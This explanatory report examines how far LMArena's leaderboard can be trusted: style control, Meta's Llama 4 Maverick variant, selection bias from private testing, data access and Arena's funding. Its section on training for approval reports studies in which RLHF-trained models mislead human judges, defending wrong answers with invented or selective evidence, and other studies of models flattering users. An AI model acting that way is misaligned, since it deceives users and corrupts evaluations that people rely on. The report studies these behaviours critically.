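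These win rates are unadjusted, so they include any advantage cheerful answers had in length or accuracy. In the regression, a very positive tone had a weight of 0.029 and a neutral tone −0.026, compared with 0.238 for length. The weight for emojis was almost zero. Adjusting for tone as well as style lowered Grok-3 and raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Chen and colleagues planned to add the tone adjustment to every category. But when LMArena released 140,000 battles that summer, its style-control data covered length and formatting but not tone. The style weights had stayed fairly stable over time, so there was no sign that voters were learning to discount long answers.

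### Bias or quality?

Style control removes an association between style and winning, whatever its cause. The weight for length comes mainly from comparing votes on the same pair of models. If model A beats model B more often when A's answer is unusually long for that pair, length gets a positive weight. But A's answer may be longer because it includes a step that a shorter answer would skip. LMSYS gave the example of a reasoning question, where showing the working can make an answer both longer and better.

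Suppose one developer trains a model to check its arithmetic at the end of every answer, and another trains a model to add a paragraph of padding. If both models' answers grow by one unit, style control deducts 43 points from each.

*What Wins a Vote?* (2026) examined about 137,000 votes from compar:IA, the French government's platform. The change in a model's rating after style control had a correlation of −0.98 with how heavily the model formatted its answers, and two Mistral models that used a lot of formatting moved down. The correlation confirms that the adjustment works as designed, but according to the study, heavy formatting may have either swayed voters or made good answers clearer.

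Comparing the rankings before and after style control with tests that don't depend on votes can help show whether the adjustment removes real differences in quality. Across ten models in *RSI Arena*, the human ratings had a correlation of 0.73 with progress on such tests before style control and 0.72 after it, although the adjustment narrowed the spread between the best and worst models from 365 points to 208. If style had only been hiding differences in ability, the correlation should have risen. With ten models and 795 votes, however, the comparison could easily miss a moderate improvement.

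The weights also differed from Arena's. Lists (0.29) and bold text (0.22) mattered more than length (0.17), so Arena's figures may not apply to other platforms.

The evidence that winning answers can be worse is stronger in medicine. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) compared models' answers to clinical cases and found that the preferred answers were systematically longer. They also tended to get lower ratings on safety-critical criteria, for both short and long case descriptions.

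Arena could measure the effect of formatting directly by showing randomly chosen voters an answer as the model wrote it and showing the rest the same words without headings, lists or bold text. Any difference in win rates beyond chance would then come from the formatting. Length would be harder to test this way, because lengthening an answer usually changes its content. LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomized trials, but the 2025 study of tone again relied on ordinary votes.

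### What the formula leaves out

Style control can adjust only for features that it measures. Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, looked at a wider range in 10,000 English-language Arena conversations from the summer of 2024. A language model compared the two answers in each battle on traits such as confidence and politeness. The researchers then calculated how often voters chose the answer with more of a trait, minus how often they chose the one with less:

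| Trait | Difference, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| More structured formatting | +17 |
| More verbose | +16 |
| More factually correct | +11 |
| More confident statements | +10 |
| Acknowledges limits or uncertainty more | −5 |
| Refuses to answer | −5 |

Voters tended to choose confident answers and reject ones that admitted doubt, and Arena's standard style control doesn't adjust for either trait. These are correlations, and some confident answers deserve to win because they are right. But a model that states a guess as a fact could gain votes without style control lowering its score.

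Developers can adapt to the adjusted score too. Lengthening every answer should not help on average, because the formula now deducts roughly what the extra length gains. But the deduction is the same for every kind of question. If long answers win votes on requests for advice and lose them on arithmetic, a model that writes at length only when giving advice will gain more from length than the formula deducts. A developer could also make answers shorter and more flattering.

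### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick on April 5, 2025, and advertised an Arena score of 1417, which put it in second place. According to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, the score belonged to a different version than the one people could download. That version was Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, which Meta described as "optimized for conversationality".

Testers soon noticed that the downloadable model behaved differently. According to *Meta's Maverick AI Falls Short in LM Arena Benchmark Rankings*, Meta replied that it experimented with many versions, and that the one on the leaderboard was a "chat optimized version" that also did well there. Singh and colleagues later counted 27 private variants that Meta had tested before the launch. Meta's head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, denied that Meta had trained on test questions and blamed early problems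 at the services running the model for the uneven quality users reported.

Arena's rules did not specifically forbid customized models. In a statement reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), Arena said that Meta's reading of Arena's policy "did not match what we expect from model providers" and that Meta should have made the customization clearer. Arena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles, promised to rank the public version, and updated its leaderboard policies to prevent similar confusion.

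The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reported that the public version ranked 32nd by April 12. Scores were close together, so the drop looked larger in ranks than in points.

Findeis and colleagues gave the public model the questions from the published battles and had a language model compare the new answers with the experimental version's. The experimental version was more verbose in at least 97% of the pairs. It was also almost always more enthusiastic, used more bold and italic text, and engaged more actively with the user. It was somewhat less likely to follow a format the user had asked for. A reader commenting on the newsletter thezvi complained that nearly every answer opened by praising the question.

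The comparison shows a large difference in style but not how many votes that difference won. The rankings give a rough idea. With style control, the experimental version fell only from second to fifth, still far above the public version's 32nd place. Differences in length and formatting, as Arena measured them, therefore probably explain only a small part of the gap. Tone and flattery could explain more of it, but so could better answers. Meta has not published enough about the experimental version to rule out better answers.

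The experimental version also kept much of its appeal to voters. It ranked ninth, 57 points behind Gemini 2.5 Pro, in LMArena's unadjusted worked example, which used battles from April to July 2025.

### Training a model to win approval

Developers can train a language model on human preferences by first building a reward model, which predicts which answers people will prefer, and then training the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* tested this method with a reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes.

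The researchers trained Llama-2-7B, a small Meta model, to answer questions about long passages by choosing one of two options and arguing for it. They recruited 35 people with experience in reading and question answering to judge the answers. These judges had three minutes for each answer and earned more for correct judgments.

After the training, people approved of the model's answers 9.4 percentage points more often, although the answers were hardly more accurate. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, people approved of 46.7% of its original answers and 70.2% of its new ones. Their overall error rate in judging answers rose from 40.8% to 48.2%.

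A second reward model, trained on judgments of that task, led to the same problem. The trained models defended wrong answers with invented or selectively chosen evidence. In a programming experiment, models were rewarded for passing two simple tests. Approval rose by 14.3 points, but correctness again improved little, and the programs became harder to read.

The experiment shows that training on Arena votes can make a model more persuasive when it is wrong, so that more factual errors win votes. The size of the effect may differ for today's much stronger models. Unlike the experiment's participants, Arena's voters have no three-minute limit, but they earn nothing for being right.

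Training for a friendlier tone can do similar harm. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) found that warmer models also became more sycophantic, meaning more likely to tell users what they want to hear.

Researchers have often blamed sycophancy on training with human preferences. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) found that much of it appears earlier. The study used three open models whose developers had released copies from each stage of training, including supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers before preference training begins. It tested whether the models abandoned correct answers under pressure, agreed with users' opinions and protected users' self-image.

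In nine comparisons (three tests on each of three models), preference training raised sycophancy in four, by an average of 4.2 percentage points, lowered it in four and left it unchanged in one. In all nine, the model's sycophancy score before preference training was at least 92% of its score afterwards. For example, Tülu 3's score for protecting users' self-image rose from 47.5% to 74.5% during supervised fine-tuning, then slipped to 73.7%.

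These results weaken the claim that preference training is the main source of flattery. Yang and colleagues did not test training on Arena's votes, so it could still affect flattery. The example answers may also come from older models that had already learned to please people.

Some of the disagreement may come from how researchers measure sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) argues that a model can change its answer either because it gives the user's claim a lot of weight or because it was already unsure. Training after the initial stage mostly changes how sure a model is of its answers. A count of changed answers can therefore rise or fall even if the model gives users' claims about as much weight as before.

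A ranking's validity depends more on whether voters reward flattery than on where models learned it. The same paper cites a study of 11 models that found that preference datasets reward sycophantic behaviour. In 48% of cases, the models supported whichever side of a moral conflict the user took. Someone who asks Arena about a quarrel with a friend may well vote for the answer that takes their side.

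### The case for counting style

Style is also part of what people want from an answer. A well-organized explanation is easier to use than a block of text, and in a scene about a lamia, the tone is part of the work. LMArena considers tone, formatting and emotional resonance, along with helpfulness, to be components of human preference worth studying. In its reply to Singh and colleagues, it argued that a model can't gain substantially on the leaderboard without really improving.

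This argument depends on what counts as an improvement. The experimental Maverick was better if the goal was to please Arena's voters, but its rank misled people who expected the same behaviour from the model they could download.

Findeis and colleagues also examined MultiPref, a dataset in which experts and non-experts judged the same answers. On the measure they used for Arena, the preference for more verbose answers was 30 to 32 points among experts and 37 among non-experts. Since even experts chose the longer answer much more often than the shorter one, the preference isn't limited to careless or uninformed voters.

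Goedecke, in *Why are model arena leaderboards dominated by slop?*, argues that people judge answers differently when they are trying to get work done. They may enjoy a long, friendly reply full of emojis when comparing two chatbots, but want whatever solves the problem fastest when fixing a program. Goedecke offers this to explain why Claude models had a better reputation among users in 2024 than their leaderboard positions suggested. The explanation is plausible, though Arena's near-zero weight for emojis suggests that emojis win few votes. Willison noted that OpenAI advertised "Fewer emojis" in a March 2025 update to GPT-4o that reached second place.

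Users may also tire of praise when they use a model every day, and a vote on a single conversation can't measure that. OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT model in 2025 over concerns that it flattered users and agreed with them too much.

The unadjusted list is more useful to someone who shares the voters' tastes and will accept answers in a model's usual style. The adjusted list suits someone who plans to specify the length and format, for example by asking for three plain sentences. But its scores are still estimates based on answers in each model's usual style, and a model that writes excellent long answers may leave out something important when it has to be brief.

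## Can a developer raise its score by testing many versions in private?

If a developer enters 27 identical versions of a model on Arena, collects 3,000 votes for each and publishes only the highest score, that score will be about 13 points too high on average. Arena allows something close to this, since developers can test private variants (unreleased versions under code names) and see the scores before choosing which one to release.

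Singh and colleagues argued in April 2025 that testing many versions in private distorts the leaderboard. Arena replied that the distortion is small and soon disappears. The evidence mostly supports Arena's claim that it is small, but it disappears only if new votes arrive after the developer has chosen a version.

### Choosing the luckiest version

Suppose N versions are equally good and each score has a standard error of s. The scores scatter around one true value by chance, and the highest usually lies above it. If the errors follow a bell curve, the highest score exceeds the true value by an average of 0.56s for two versions, 1.5s for 10, 2.0s for 27 and 2.25s for 50. With s = 347/√n for n votes per version, the average excess in points is:

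| Versions tested | 1,000 votes each | 3,000 votes each | 10,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 10 | 17 | 10 | 5 |
| 27 | 22 | 13 | 7 |
| 50 | 25 | 14 | 8 |

A score based on 3,000 votes has a margin of error of about ±12 points. With 27 versions, the winner's score exceeds its true score by about that much on average, so its 95% interval would miss the true score about half the time instead of one time in twenty.

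Even a slightly inflated score matters among the top models. If a developer tested ten equally good versions and published only the highest score, luck would add about 8 points, assuming a margin of error like Gemini 4 Carbon's in mid-November 2026. That is twice Carbon's lead at the time.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) reached similar figures by resampling real Arena votes. In a set of 4,676 battles, with a median of 163 votes per model, choosing the best of 27 versions would add 45 points. At 3,464 votes, the median when a model joins the live leaderboard, the projected gain is about 10 points. If one LLM judge with one set of instructions replaced the voters, the gain at 3,464 votes would still be 41 points, because a judge's biases don't average out over more battles.

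### Choosing a better version

In practice, the versions usually differ. A developer might train one on more code and another to give shorter answers. One of them may truly win more votes, and choosing that one is not a measurement error.

In practice, the highest score reflects both quality and luck. If the versions' true scores have a standard deviation of σ, the winner's lead over the average version splits into a real part and a lucky part in the ratio σ² to s². For 27 versions with 3,000 votes each:

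| Spread of true scores (σ) | Winner's apparent gain | Real part | Lucky part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13 | 0 | 13 |
| 5 | 16 | 6 | 10 |
| 10 | 24 | 17 | 7 |
| 20 | 42 | 38 | 4 |

A developer gains more from testing several versions when they differ more, and a smaller share of that gain is luck. Arena defends private testing on these grounds, arguing that a good benchmark should help people find the best model. "Best" here means preferred by Arena's voters, whether for substance or style.

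Even when private testing leads a company to release a better model, it can make comparisons between companies misleading. Suppose company A's versions have an average true score of 1190 and company B's have an average of 1200, with a spread of 20 points in each. A tests ten versions with 3,000 votes each and releases the top scorer, whose true score will be about 1219 on average. B releases one version without testing and can expect 1200. The leaderboard would correctly rank A's model above B's, although B's versions are better on average and B may not have released its best one. Singh and colleagues simulated a similar case, and the weaker family of models ranked higher.

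### Asking anonymous models who they are

To find out who owned the private variants, Singh and colleagues used a program to send the models prompts such as "Who are you?" It collected 5,864 battles between January and March 2025, about 150 a day. One model, called "kronus", gave identifying answers 73 times, such as "Llama, trained by Meta." The program voted only for ties, and Arena discards battles in which a model reveals its identity, so the survey should not have affected the scores.

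Singh and colleagues traced 64 private models to ten providers but could not trace another 14. On the main leaderboard, Meta had 27, Google 10 and Amazon 7. Meta had 16 more on the leaderboard for image questions, for a total of 43.

A model's answer about who made it is imperfect evidence. Arena's experimental routers, which pass questions on to other companies' models, gave answers that named ChatGPT or a Google model, and Singh and colleagues had to reassign them by hand. They identified seven of Meta's 27 variants, "unicorn-engine-1" to "unicorn-engine-7", from only 18 answers in total. Without those seven, Meta would still have 20, twice as many as Google. Arena did not dispute the count in its reply.

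Singh and colleagues had no access to the scores of Meta's 27 variants, so they could not tell whether Meta released the highest scorer or whether all the variants were candidates for the same release.

They also inferred from how quickly the top-ranked model changed that the practice was older and more widespread. A Google model took first place on November 14, 2024, an OpenAI model on November 20, and another Google model on November 21. Developing a model takes much longer than a week, so Google had probably been testing several versions at once.

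### Who was allowed to test

Singh and colleagues described private testing as an unstated policy that benefited a few preferred companies. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, a developer with its own models on Arena. After an inquiry in November 2024, they learned in discussions with Arena's organizers that some companies were testing multiple variants. They found no private models from academic labs.

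Arena replied that any provider could test as many variants as its capacity allowed, and that its rules for unreleased models had been public since March 1, 2024. It also said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI.

Arena is right that private testing was no secret, since LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* already let providers test unreleased models anonymously. But in its reply, Arena promised that a future policy would "explicitly state" that everyone may test multiple variants, which suggests that the existing policy had not made this clear. A small lab could easily have read the rules and missed an option that Meta was using dozens of times. Cohere's nine tests are weak evidence of equal access, because Cohere had tested nothing privately before this study and entered several variants for the study itself.

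### The argument over 100 points

The paper's summary of its findings gives a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants, while its main text gives about 50 points from testing 20. The two figures can't come from the same simulation, because testing more variants should increase the expected highest score.

Arena objected that the 100 points came from neither the Bradley-Terry model nor Arena's votes. According to its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, the simulation drew scores from bell curves centred on 1200, and the result depended entirely on the width Singh and colleagues chose for them. The revised paper simulates battles and fits Bradley-Terry scores to them, but the result still depends on the assumed differences between versions.

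The best-of-N formula supports Arena here. A 100-point gain from ten versions requires scores with a standard deviation of about 65 points. Chance alone would produce that much spread only if each version had about 28 votes. For a 50-point gain from 20 versions, the figure is about 170 votes each. Arena requires at least 1,000 votes before it lists a model, so most of a gain this large would have to come from real differences between the versions.

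LMArena estimated the effect of chance at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The formula gives 14 points if there are no ties, but ties reduce the chance error. Tang and colleagues found that 30% to 40% of votes in LMArena's data were ties, which lowers the result to between 11 and 12 points, so LMArena's figure is sound for identical versions.

In an appendix, Singh and colleagues calculate 17.7 points for the same case. They multiply the standard error by √(2 ln N), an approximation that is about 24% too high for 50 versions. For versions whose true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, they calculate a gain of about 56 points. The more exact formula gives 47. Of those points, 43 are a real difference between the winner and the average version, and 4 are luck.

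An 11-point gain can still change ranks. On November 22, 2026, the third and fourth models were tied at 1512 points, and 11 more points would have put either one above the second-place model. Arena's reply that any "non-trivial boost" must come from substantial improvements is therefore too strong when scores are this close.

### The same model entered twice

Singh and colleagues also tested the effect on Arena itself. In March 2025 they entered two copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B without telling Arena that they were identical. They used only two to avoid taking up too much of the voters' time. They also entered two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, both strong candidates for release by Cohere's internal measures.

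| Versions | Lower score | Higher score | Gap | Models in between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 1052 (±21/22) | 1069 (±19/23) | 17 | 4 |
| Different | 1059 (±18/23) | 1097 (±29/25) | 38 | 9 |

Arena answered that the intervals for the identical versions overlapped, and gave the lower score as 1054. Chance easily explains such a gap, since it would produce one at least this large about one time in four.

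This also confirms the basic argument against selective publication, because a developer that published only the 1069 would have a higher score and four fewer models above it without improving its model. On average, choosing the better of two such scores adds about 6 points.

The two different versions probably differed in quality. Their scores were 38 points apart, with a margin of error of about ±34 on that gap, so chance alone would rarely produce it, even though the individual intervals overlap. However, Singh and colleagues describe the two scores as the "extreme ends" of those the versions obtained, so 38 points may overstate the usual gap. If the gap mostly reflected quality, releasing the better version was a sensible decision, though the developer needed Arena's voters to identify that version.

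### Fresh votes after the choice

Arena's other main argument is that selection bias "quickly goes to zero" because new votes keep arriving. New votes are free of the bias because they did not affect which version the developer chose. But if the old votes stay in the calculation, the new votes only dilute the bias. With n votes before the choice and m after it, the remaining excess in the score is roughly the original excess multiplied by n/(n + m).

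For the best of 27 identical versions with 3,000 votes each, the excess starts at about 13 points:

| Fresh votes after the choice | Remaining excess |
|---|---|
| 0 | 13 |
| 2,000 | 8 |
| 3,000 | 6 |
| 27,000 | 1 |

Arena could remove the bias immediately by dropping the old votes, although a score based on 2,000 new votes would have a margin of error of about ±15 points. It made a similar change on July 12, 2026, when it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards, including those for code and search, using only votes from July 1 onwards. Arena did not give a reason in its changelog.

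Fresh votes also come too late for a launch announcement. A developer that advertises its score on release day, as Meta did with Llama 4 Maverick, relies on votes cast before the public could try the model. News reports may repeat that score long after the leaderboard has corrected it.

### How many hidden versions can a lead survive?

Outsiders rarely know how many versions a developer tested. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, therefore calculate how many hidden versions it would take to make a published lead unconvincing. They assume that none of the developer's versions is truly better than a given rival, then work out how often the highest-scoring one would still lead that rival by at least the published margin.

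Suppose two Arena models have 3,000 votes each and independent chance errors. In a one-sided test at the 5% level, a lead of about 15 points would be significant if the leading model's developer had entered only one version. If the developer had entered 27 versions and published the best, the lead would have to be about 24 points.

The required standard of evidence is lower when the versions' errors are similar, because scores that rise and fall together give the developer less to choose from. This matters most on fixed tests, where related models often fail the same questions. In Yang and Chen's examples, 27 related versions required the same standard of evidence as 5 to 19 independent ones. On Arena, each version is tested with different questions and voters, so the chance errors should be closer to independent.

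Yang and Chen applied their method to the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks models on fixed tests, and found that 391 of 394 leads between neighbouring models were too small to be convincing, even if no versions were hidden. Arena's top ranks have the same problem, since Carbon's lead in mid-November was well within its margin of error.

The method assumes that the developer fixed its set of versions in advance. It doesn't cover a developer that studies the first results and trains the next version to do better, which is a natural way to use private testing. In that case, the number of versions would understate how much the developer had adapted to the leaderboard. Fresh votes would still remove the luck from the final score, but not any advantage gained by adapting to Arena's voters.

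### The rules in 2026

In its reply to Singh and colleagues, Arena promised to mark a score as "provisional" if the developer had tested more than ten models in parallel. The mark would stay until the released model had 2,000 fresh votes. Arena's policy of April 30, 2026 applies more broadly, to any model that a developer tested anonymously and later released, however many variants there were. The score stays "preliminary" until the model has "enough" fresh votes, but Arena doesn't state in the policy how many are enough or whether the earlier votes still count towards the final score.

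Other rules deal with the problem that Llama 4 exposed, when the ranked model was not the one people could download. A developer can have a model listed shortly before its full release if it meets several conditions:

- It must offer the model in Arena's ordinary chat and publicly commit to releasing it within two weeks.
- It must confirm in writing that the tested model and the release model are identical.
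- It must give Arena access for at least 30 days.

If the two models differ, Arena removes the listing until it can evaluate the released one. It does the same if the developer misses the two-week deadline or withdraws access early. The written confirmation is a promise rather than a technical check, and the policy doesn't explain how Arena would detect a difference. A newer version, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, keeps these rules and requires the public release to be global.

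Developers may still test multiple variants, subject to Arena's capacity, and the policy sets no maximum. Singh and colleagues had recommended a public limit, such as three at a time, and permanent publication of every result. Arena still shares the results of anonymous tests only with the developer, then removes the model from the platform. A developer can also withdraw an unreleased model before the test is complete, but Arena won't stop a test of a public model and publishes the score at the end.

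Arena first responded to the study by saying that it publishes a score only for the model a developer releases, so the developer can't simply report its highest test result. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, pointed out that this doesn't prevent cherry-picking, because the developer can release whichever version scored highest. He asked for a footnote next to the top model giving the number of versions tested and the scores of the unreleased ones, but the 2026 policy requires neither.

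## What can outsiders check, and what stays hidden?

Anyone can download the program that computes Arena's rankings, but outsiders can't recompute the current list, because Arena releases only part of the votes. In July 2025 it released about 140,000 votes, equal to 1.5% of the 9,241,799 behind its text leaderboard on November 22, 2026. None of the released votes involves a model from the November top ten, because all ten came out later.

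### What a recalculation needs

| Needed | What Arena publishes | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Code | The Arena-Rank package | The program that collects and cleans the votes |
| Votes | Samples | Most of the record |
| Questions and answers | Full conversations for some samples | The other conversations |
| Voters' identities | A number for each session | A code linking one person's sessions |
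| Sampling rules | General principles | The probability of each matchup |
| Filters | Short descriptions | Exact rules and thresholds |

The code is the most open part. LMSYS's original program went unmaintained after the platform became a company, and its replacement, Arena-Rank, has a licence that lets anyone use and change it. LMArena says the package computes every leaderboard on its site. But the package starts from a finished table of battles, and LMArena kept the program that prepares the table separate. Someone who runs the published example on the July 2025 votes should get the same scores as LMArena, which would confirm the arithmetic but not that the table was complete.

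Older vote records are much larger. Singh and colleagues used about 1.9 million public battle records without the questions, and another 100,000 with them, from April 2023 to January 2025. Even if we add the July 2025 release and ignore any overlap, these records come to 2.1 million votes, less than a quarter of the November 2026 total. They are useful for testing ranking methods but contain almost no data on the models people now choose between.

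A small random sample of current votes could expose a gross error but not confirm the order at the top. If Arena published 1.5% of them, the margins of error would be about eight times as wide as on the full list. Gemini 4 Argon's margin in mid-November would grow from ±5 to about ±40, which is more than the gap between the first and fifteenth models. Outsiders can audit Arena's method and old votes but not today's ranks, although its policy states that with the open code and the released data, "anyone can audit our leaderboard".

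The July 2025 data also make it hard to study individual voters. The main fields that LMArena lists include a session number but no voter ID. An outsider can see that one session reached 118 votes, but couldn't tell if one person had opened 118 separate sessions.

In September 2025, Arena added a filter that removes the votes of users with statistically unusual voting patterns. According to Arena's changelog, it targets people who vote arbitrarily. Without voter codes and the filter's exact rule, outsiders can't check whether it also removes the votes of careful people with unusual tastes.

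The changelog helps explain why scores move. In January 2026, Arena rebuilt the program that prepares its votes, fixing "several known issues" and applying its filters more consistently. It reported only minimal changes in rank but said that models with few votes could shift more. In May it began adding votes from the previous two months that it had not counted. Without the changelog, someone comparing saved copies of the list from before and after might have mistaken the resulting changes for a shift in users' preferences.

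Outsiders can also compare any score a company advertises with what the leaderboard showed at the time. In 2026 Arena released the full history of its published leaderboards, though not the votes behind them.

Outsiders can sometimes answer a specific question from a small data release. For example, Findeis and colleagues used the published Llama 4 battles to compare the ranked model with the downloadable one.

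### How often models appear

Arena's policy requires every battle to include at least one public model, and at least 20% of battles to be between two public models. Up to 80% could therefore include an unreleased model. A public model's chance of appearing is "typically uniform", but Arena adjusts it for the integrity of the leaderboard and the experience of users. Arena doesn't say how large the adjustments are.

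Published vote counts can differ widely between models. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Fable 5.1 joined the text leaderboard on the same day in September 2026, but Flash gained more than three times as many votes as Fable over the next ten weeks. Outsiders can't tell why from the counts, though Fable's higher running cost may be part of the reason.

Singh and colleagues tried to measure such differences in a 2025 audit of 243 models from 42 providers. Eight of the thirteen authors worked at Cohere, which competes with the companies the study describes as favoured. They disclosed this and said they began the work after noticing that one of Cohere's models appeared less often than proprietary ones. Through Cohere, they also had evidence that most outsiders lack, such as the questions Arena had sent to the company's models.

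They defined a model's sampling rate as the share of a day's battles in which it took part. For each provider, they reported the highest rate that any of its models reached on any day between January and March 2025:

| Provider | Highest daily rate |
|---|---|
| Google, OpenAI | 34% |
| xAI | 22.0% |
| Meta | 17.9% |
| Reka | 3.3% |

According to the audit, 38 public models were still active that spring. If they had been drawn evenly, each would have appeared in about 5% of battles.

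These peaks overstate the usual rates, because the researchers' program collected only about 150 battles a day, few enough for daily rates to vary by chance. A model with a steady rate of 26% would probably reach about 34% on its highest day out of forty. But chance also raises the peaks of models with low rates, so it can't explain a tenfold difference between providers.

Arena replied that it shows the best models more often for users' sake, whoever made them. This practice, like the extra battles for new models, benefits companies that often release leading models, even if Arena does not favour the companies themselves. 404 Media's headline, *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, therefore goes further than the sampling rates, which show unequal exposure but not a motive.

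Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to return to the method its founders had proposed in 2024, which gives priority to matchups whose results are most uncertain. A small lab's model with 2,000 votes would then tend to get more battles than a famous one with 20,000. Arena weights matchups, but this doesn't add votes, so rarely shown models keep wide margins of error. But it also takes many votes to separate the top models, whose scores are close, and visitors might leave if the site kept showing them weak models.

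### Which models disappear

In early 2025, Arena's code listed 47 models as retired. Singh and colleagues found 205 whose sampling rate had fallen almost to zero, and described all of them as silently removed. But some of the 205 must have been listed as retired, because 205 and 47 add up to more than the 243 models in the study. Even if all 47 were among the 205, Arena removed 158 models without listing them, almost two thirds of the models in the study.

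Open models were somewhat more likely to be removed than proprietary ones. The audit distinguished fully open-source models from open-weight ones, which people can download but often under a more restrictive licence. About 89% of the open-source models and 88% of the open-weight ones had been removed, compared with 80% of the proprietary ones. A proprietary model was therefore more than one and a half times as likely to still be active.

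Arena's rules at the time allowed it to retire a model after 3,000 votes if the same series had two newer models "and/or" more than three providers offered a strictly better model at the same or a lower price. Singh and colleagues found these criteria hard to check, partly because many models were free to use on the site, but reported that some removed models didn't meet them.

Arena has since fixed part of the problem. According to its current policy, every model retired from battles appears on a public list, so outsiders can see which models have been removed. But the policy gives only examples of reasons for retirement, and Arena reserves a general right to remove models. Outsiders therefore have no fixed rule for testing whether Arena treats open and proprietary models alike.

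### Who receives the questions

Each battle sends the user's question to two models. A company that runs its own model can store the questions it receives and so collect free examples of what Arena's users ask.

Singh and colleagues estimated each provider's share of these data from the number of battles its models had. OpenAI received 20.4% and Google 19.2%. By type of model, 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%, 41 fully open-source models received 8.9%, and proprietary models received the remaining 61.4%. If the proprietary models were the other 119 of the 243 models, they received an average of 0.52% each, compared with 0.36% for open-weight models and 0.22% for open-source ones. The gap between individual models is thus smaller than the gap between the totals, and much of the largest companies' advantage comes from having many models on the site.

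The totals also understate that advantage because they are shares of the places in battles, and every battle has two places. If Arena drew pairs at random, a company with 20.4% of the places would take part in about 37% of the battles and receive the questions from all of them.

Arena objected to the audit's figure of 8.8% for open-source models because it left out open-weight models such as Llama and Gemma. Arena's own figure for open models is 40.9%. The audit's figures for open-source and open-weight models add up to 38.6%, so the two sides nearly agree when they count the same models.

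A company that ran its own model automatically received all the questions Arena users asked that model. If another company hosted an open model, the questions went to the host, and the developer had to rely on public data or ask Arena for 20% of the data from its model's battles.

Private variants also give developers more data. When Cohere went from one variant to three for the audit's experiments, its share of the questions rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. Arena gives developers conversation data from tests of their unreleased models, with the stated purpose of helping them improve.

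### Does Arena data help a model win?

To estimate how useful such data are, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model, which is small by current standards. Each copy trained for the same number of steps, on about 166,000 examples in all. The copies differed only in the share of examples that came from Arena battles, which was 0%, 30% or 70%. The rest came from Cohere's own collection of instruction, multilingual, maths and coding data.

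They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult English questions taken from Arena. GPT-4o, acting as an LLM judge, compared each answer with one from Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The researchers also gave the copies MMLU, an older multiple-choice test of knowledge:

| Share of Arena data | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
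| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 112%, which took the model from about 205 Elo points behind Llama to level with it. With 500 questions, each win rate has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, so chance can't explain the rise. Singh and colleagues didn't try to find the best mixture, and they consider the result a conservative estimate. Because MMLU scores didn't rise, they concluded that training on Arena data improves a model's performance on Arena rather than its general ability.

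Arena correctly replied that ArenaHard is a fixed test with an LLM judge and no human votes, so the experiment provides no evidence of a 112% gain on Arena itself. Singh and colleagues point out that ArenaHard's ranking of models has a 98.6% correlation with Arena's, but a correlation among existing models might not hold for a model trained specifically on the same kind of questions. GPT-4o, the judge, may also give higher scores to some habits in answers than people would.

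The evidence for overfitting is weaker than the evidence for a gain. Training on open-ended conversation may barely raise a multiple-choice score even if it makes a model more useful. A better comparison would have trained one copy on the same amount of conversation data from a different source, then tested all the copies on open-ended questions from outside Arena. The case for overfitting would be strong if only the copies trained on Arena data had improved on ArenaHard, and they had improved nowhere else.

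Both sides largely accept that the data are useful. LMArena itself says it is positive when tests and data help developers fit their models to the preferences of millions of people. The two sides disagree about how much of an advantage the data give and whether unequal access is fair.

### Selling evaluations to the companies on the list

Arena now earns money from the developers it ranks. When the founders announced in 2025 that they would start a company, LMArena promised that the leaderboard would "never be biased towards (or against) any provider". That September it launched AI Evaluations, which sells developers and other businesses detailed analyses based on the community's votes.

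Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reported that Arena's annualised revenue (a recent period's income scaled up to a full year) reached $100 million in June 2026. It had been $30 million when Arena announced a January investment round that valued it at $1.7 billion. In October, investors put in another $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

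Arena has a conflict of interest because it is funded by companies it ranks (TechCrunch, *The leaderboard "you can't game," funded by the companies it ranks*). Credit-rating agencies have a similar problem, because the borrowers they rate pay them. Arena could help a customer without falsifying any votes, because some of its routine, reasonable choices about filters, categories and when to retire a model can move a score by a few points, enough to change the order at the top.

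Sacra, a firm that researches private companies for investors, reports that Arena charges customers based on how many battles, votes and questions they use. Arena therefore earns more when developers test more, and a limit on private variants, which Singh and colleagues had recommended, could now reduce its revenue.

Arena also has a strong reason to stay neutral, because its customers compete with one another and none would want to pay for a ranking that secretly favoured a rival. But this incentive protects small labs less well. Large developers may all benefit from generous private testing and extra data, so competition among them gives Arena little reason to restrict either.

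LMArena made several commitments when it launched the service:

- It will evaluate all models by the same method, whatever its commercial interests.
- It will always give a "sizable portion" of sampling to public and open-source models.
- Key datasets and research will stay public.
- Open-weight developers and nonprofits will get flexible prices.

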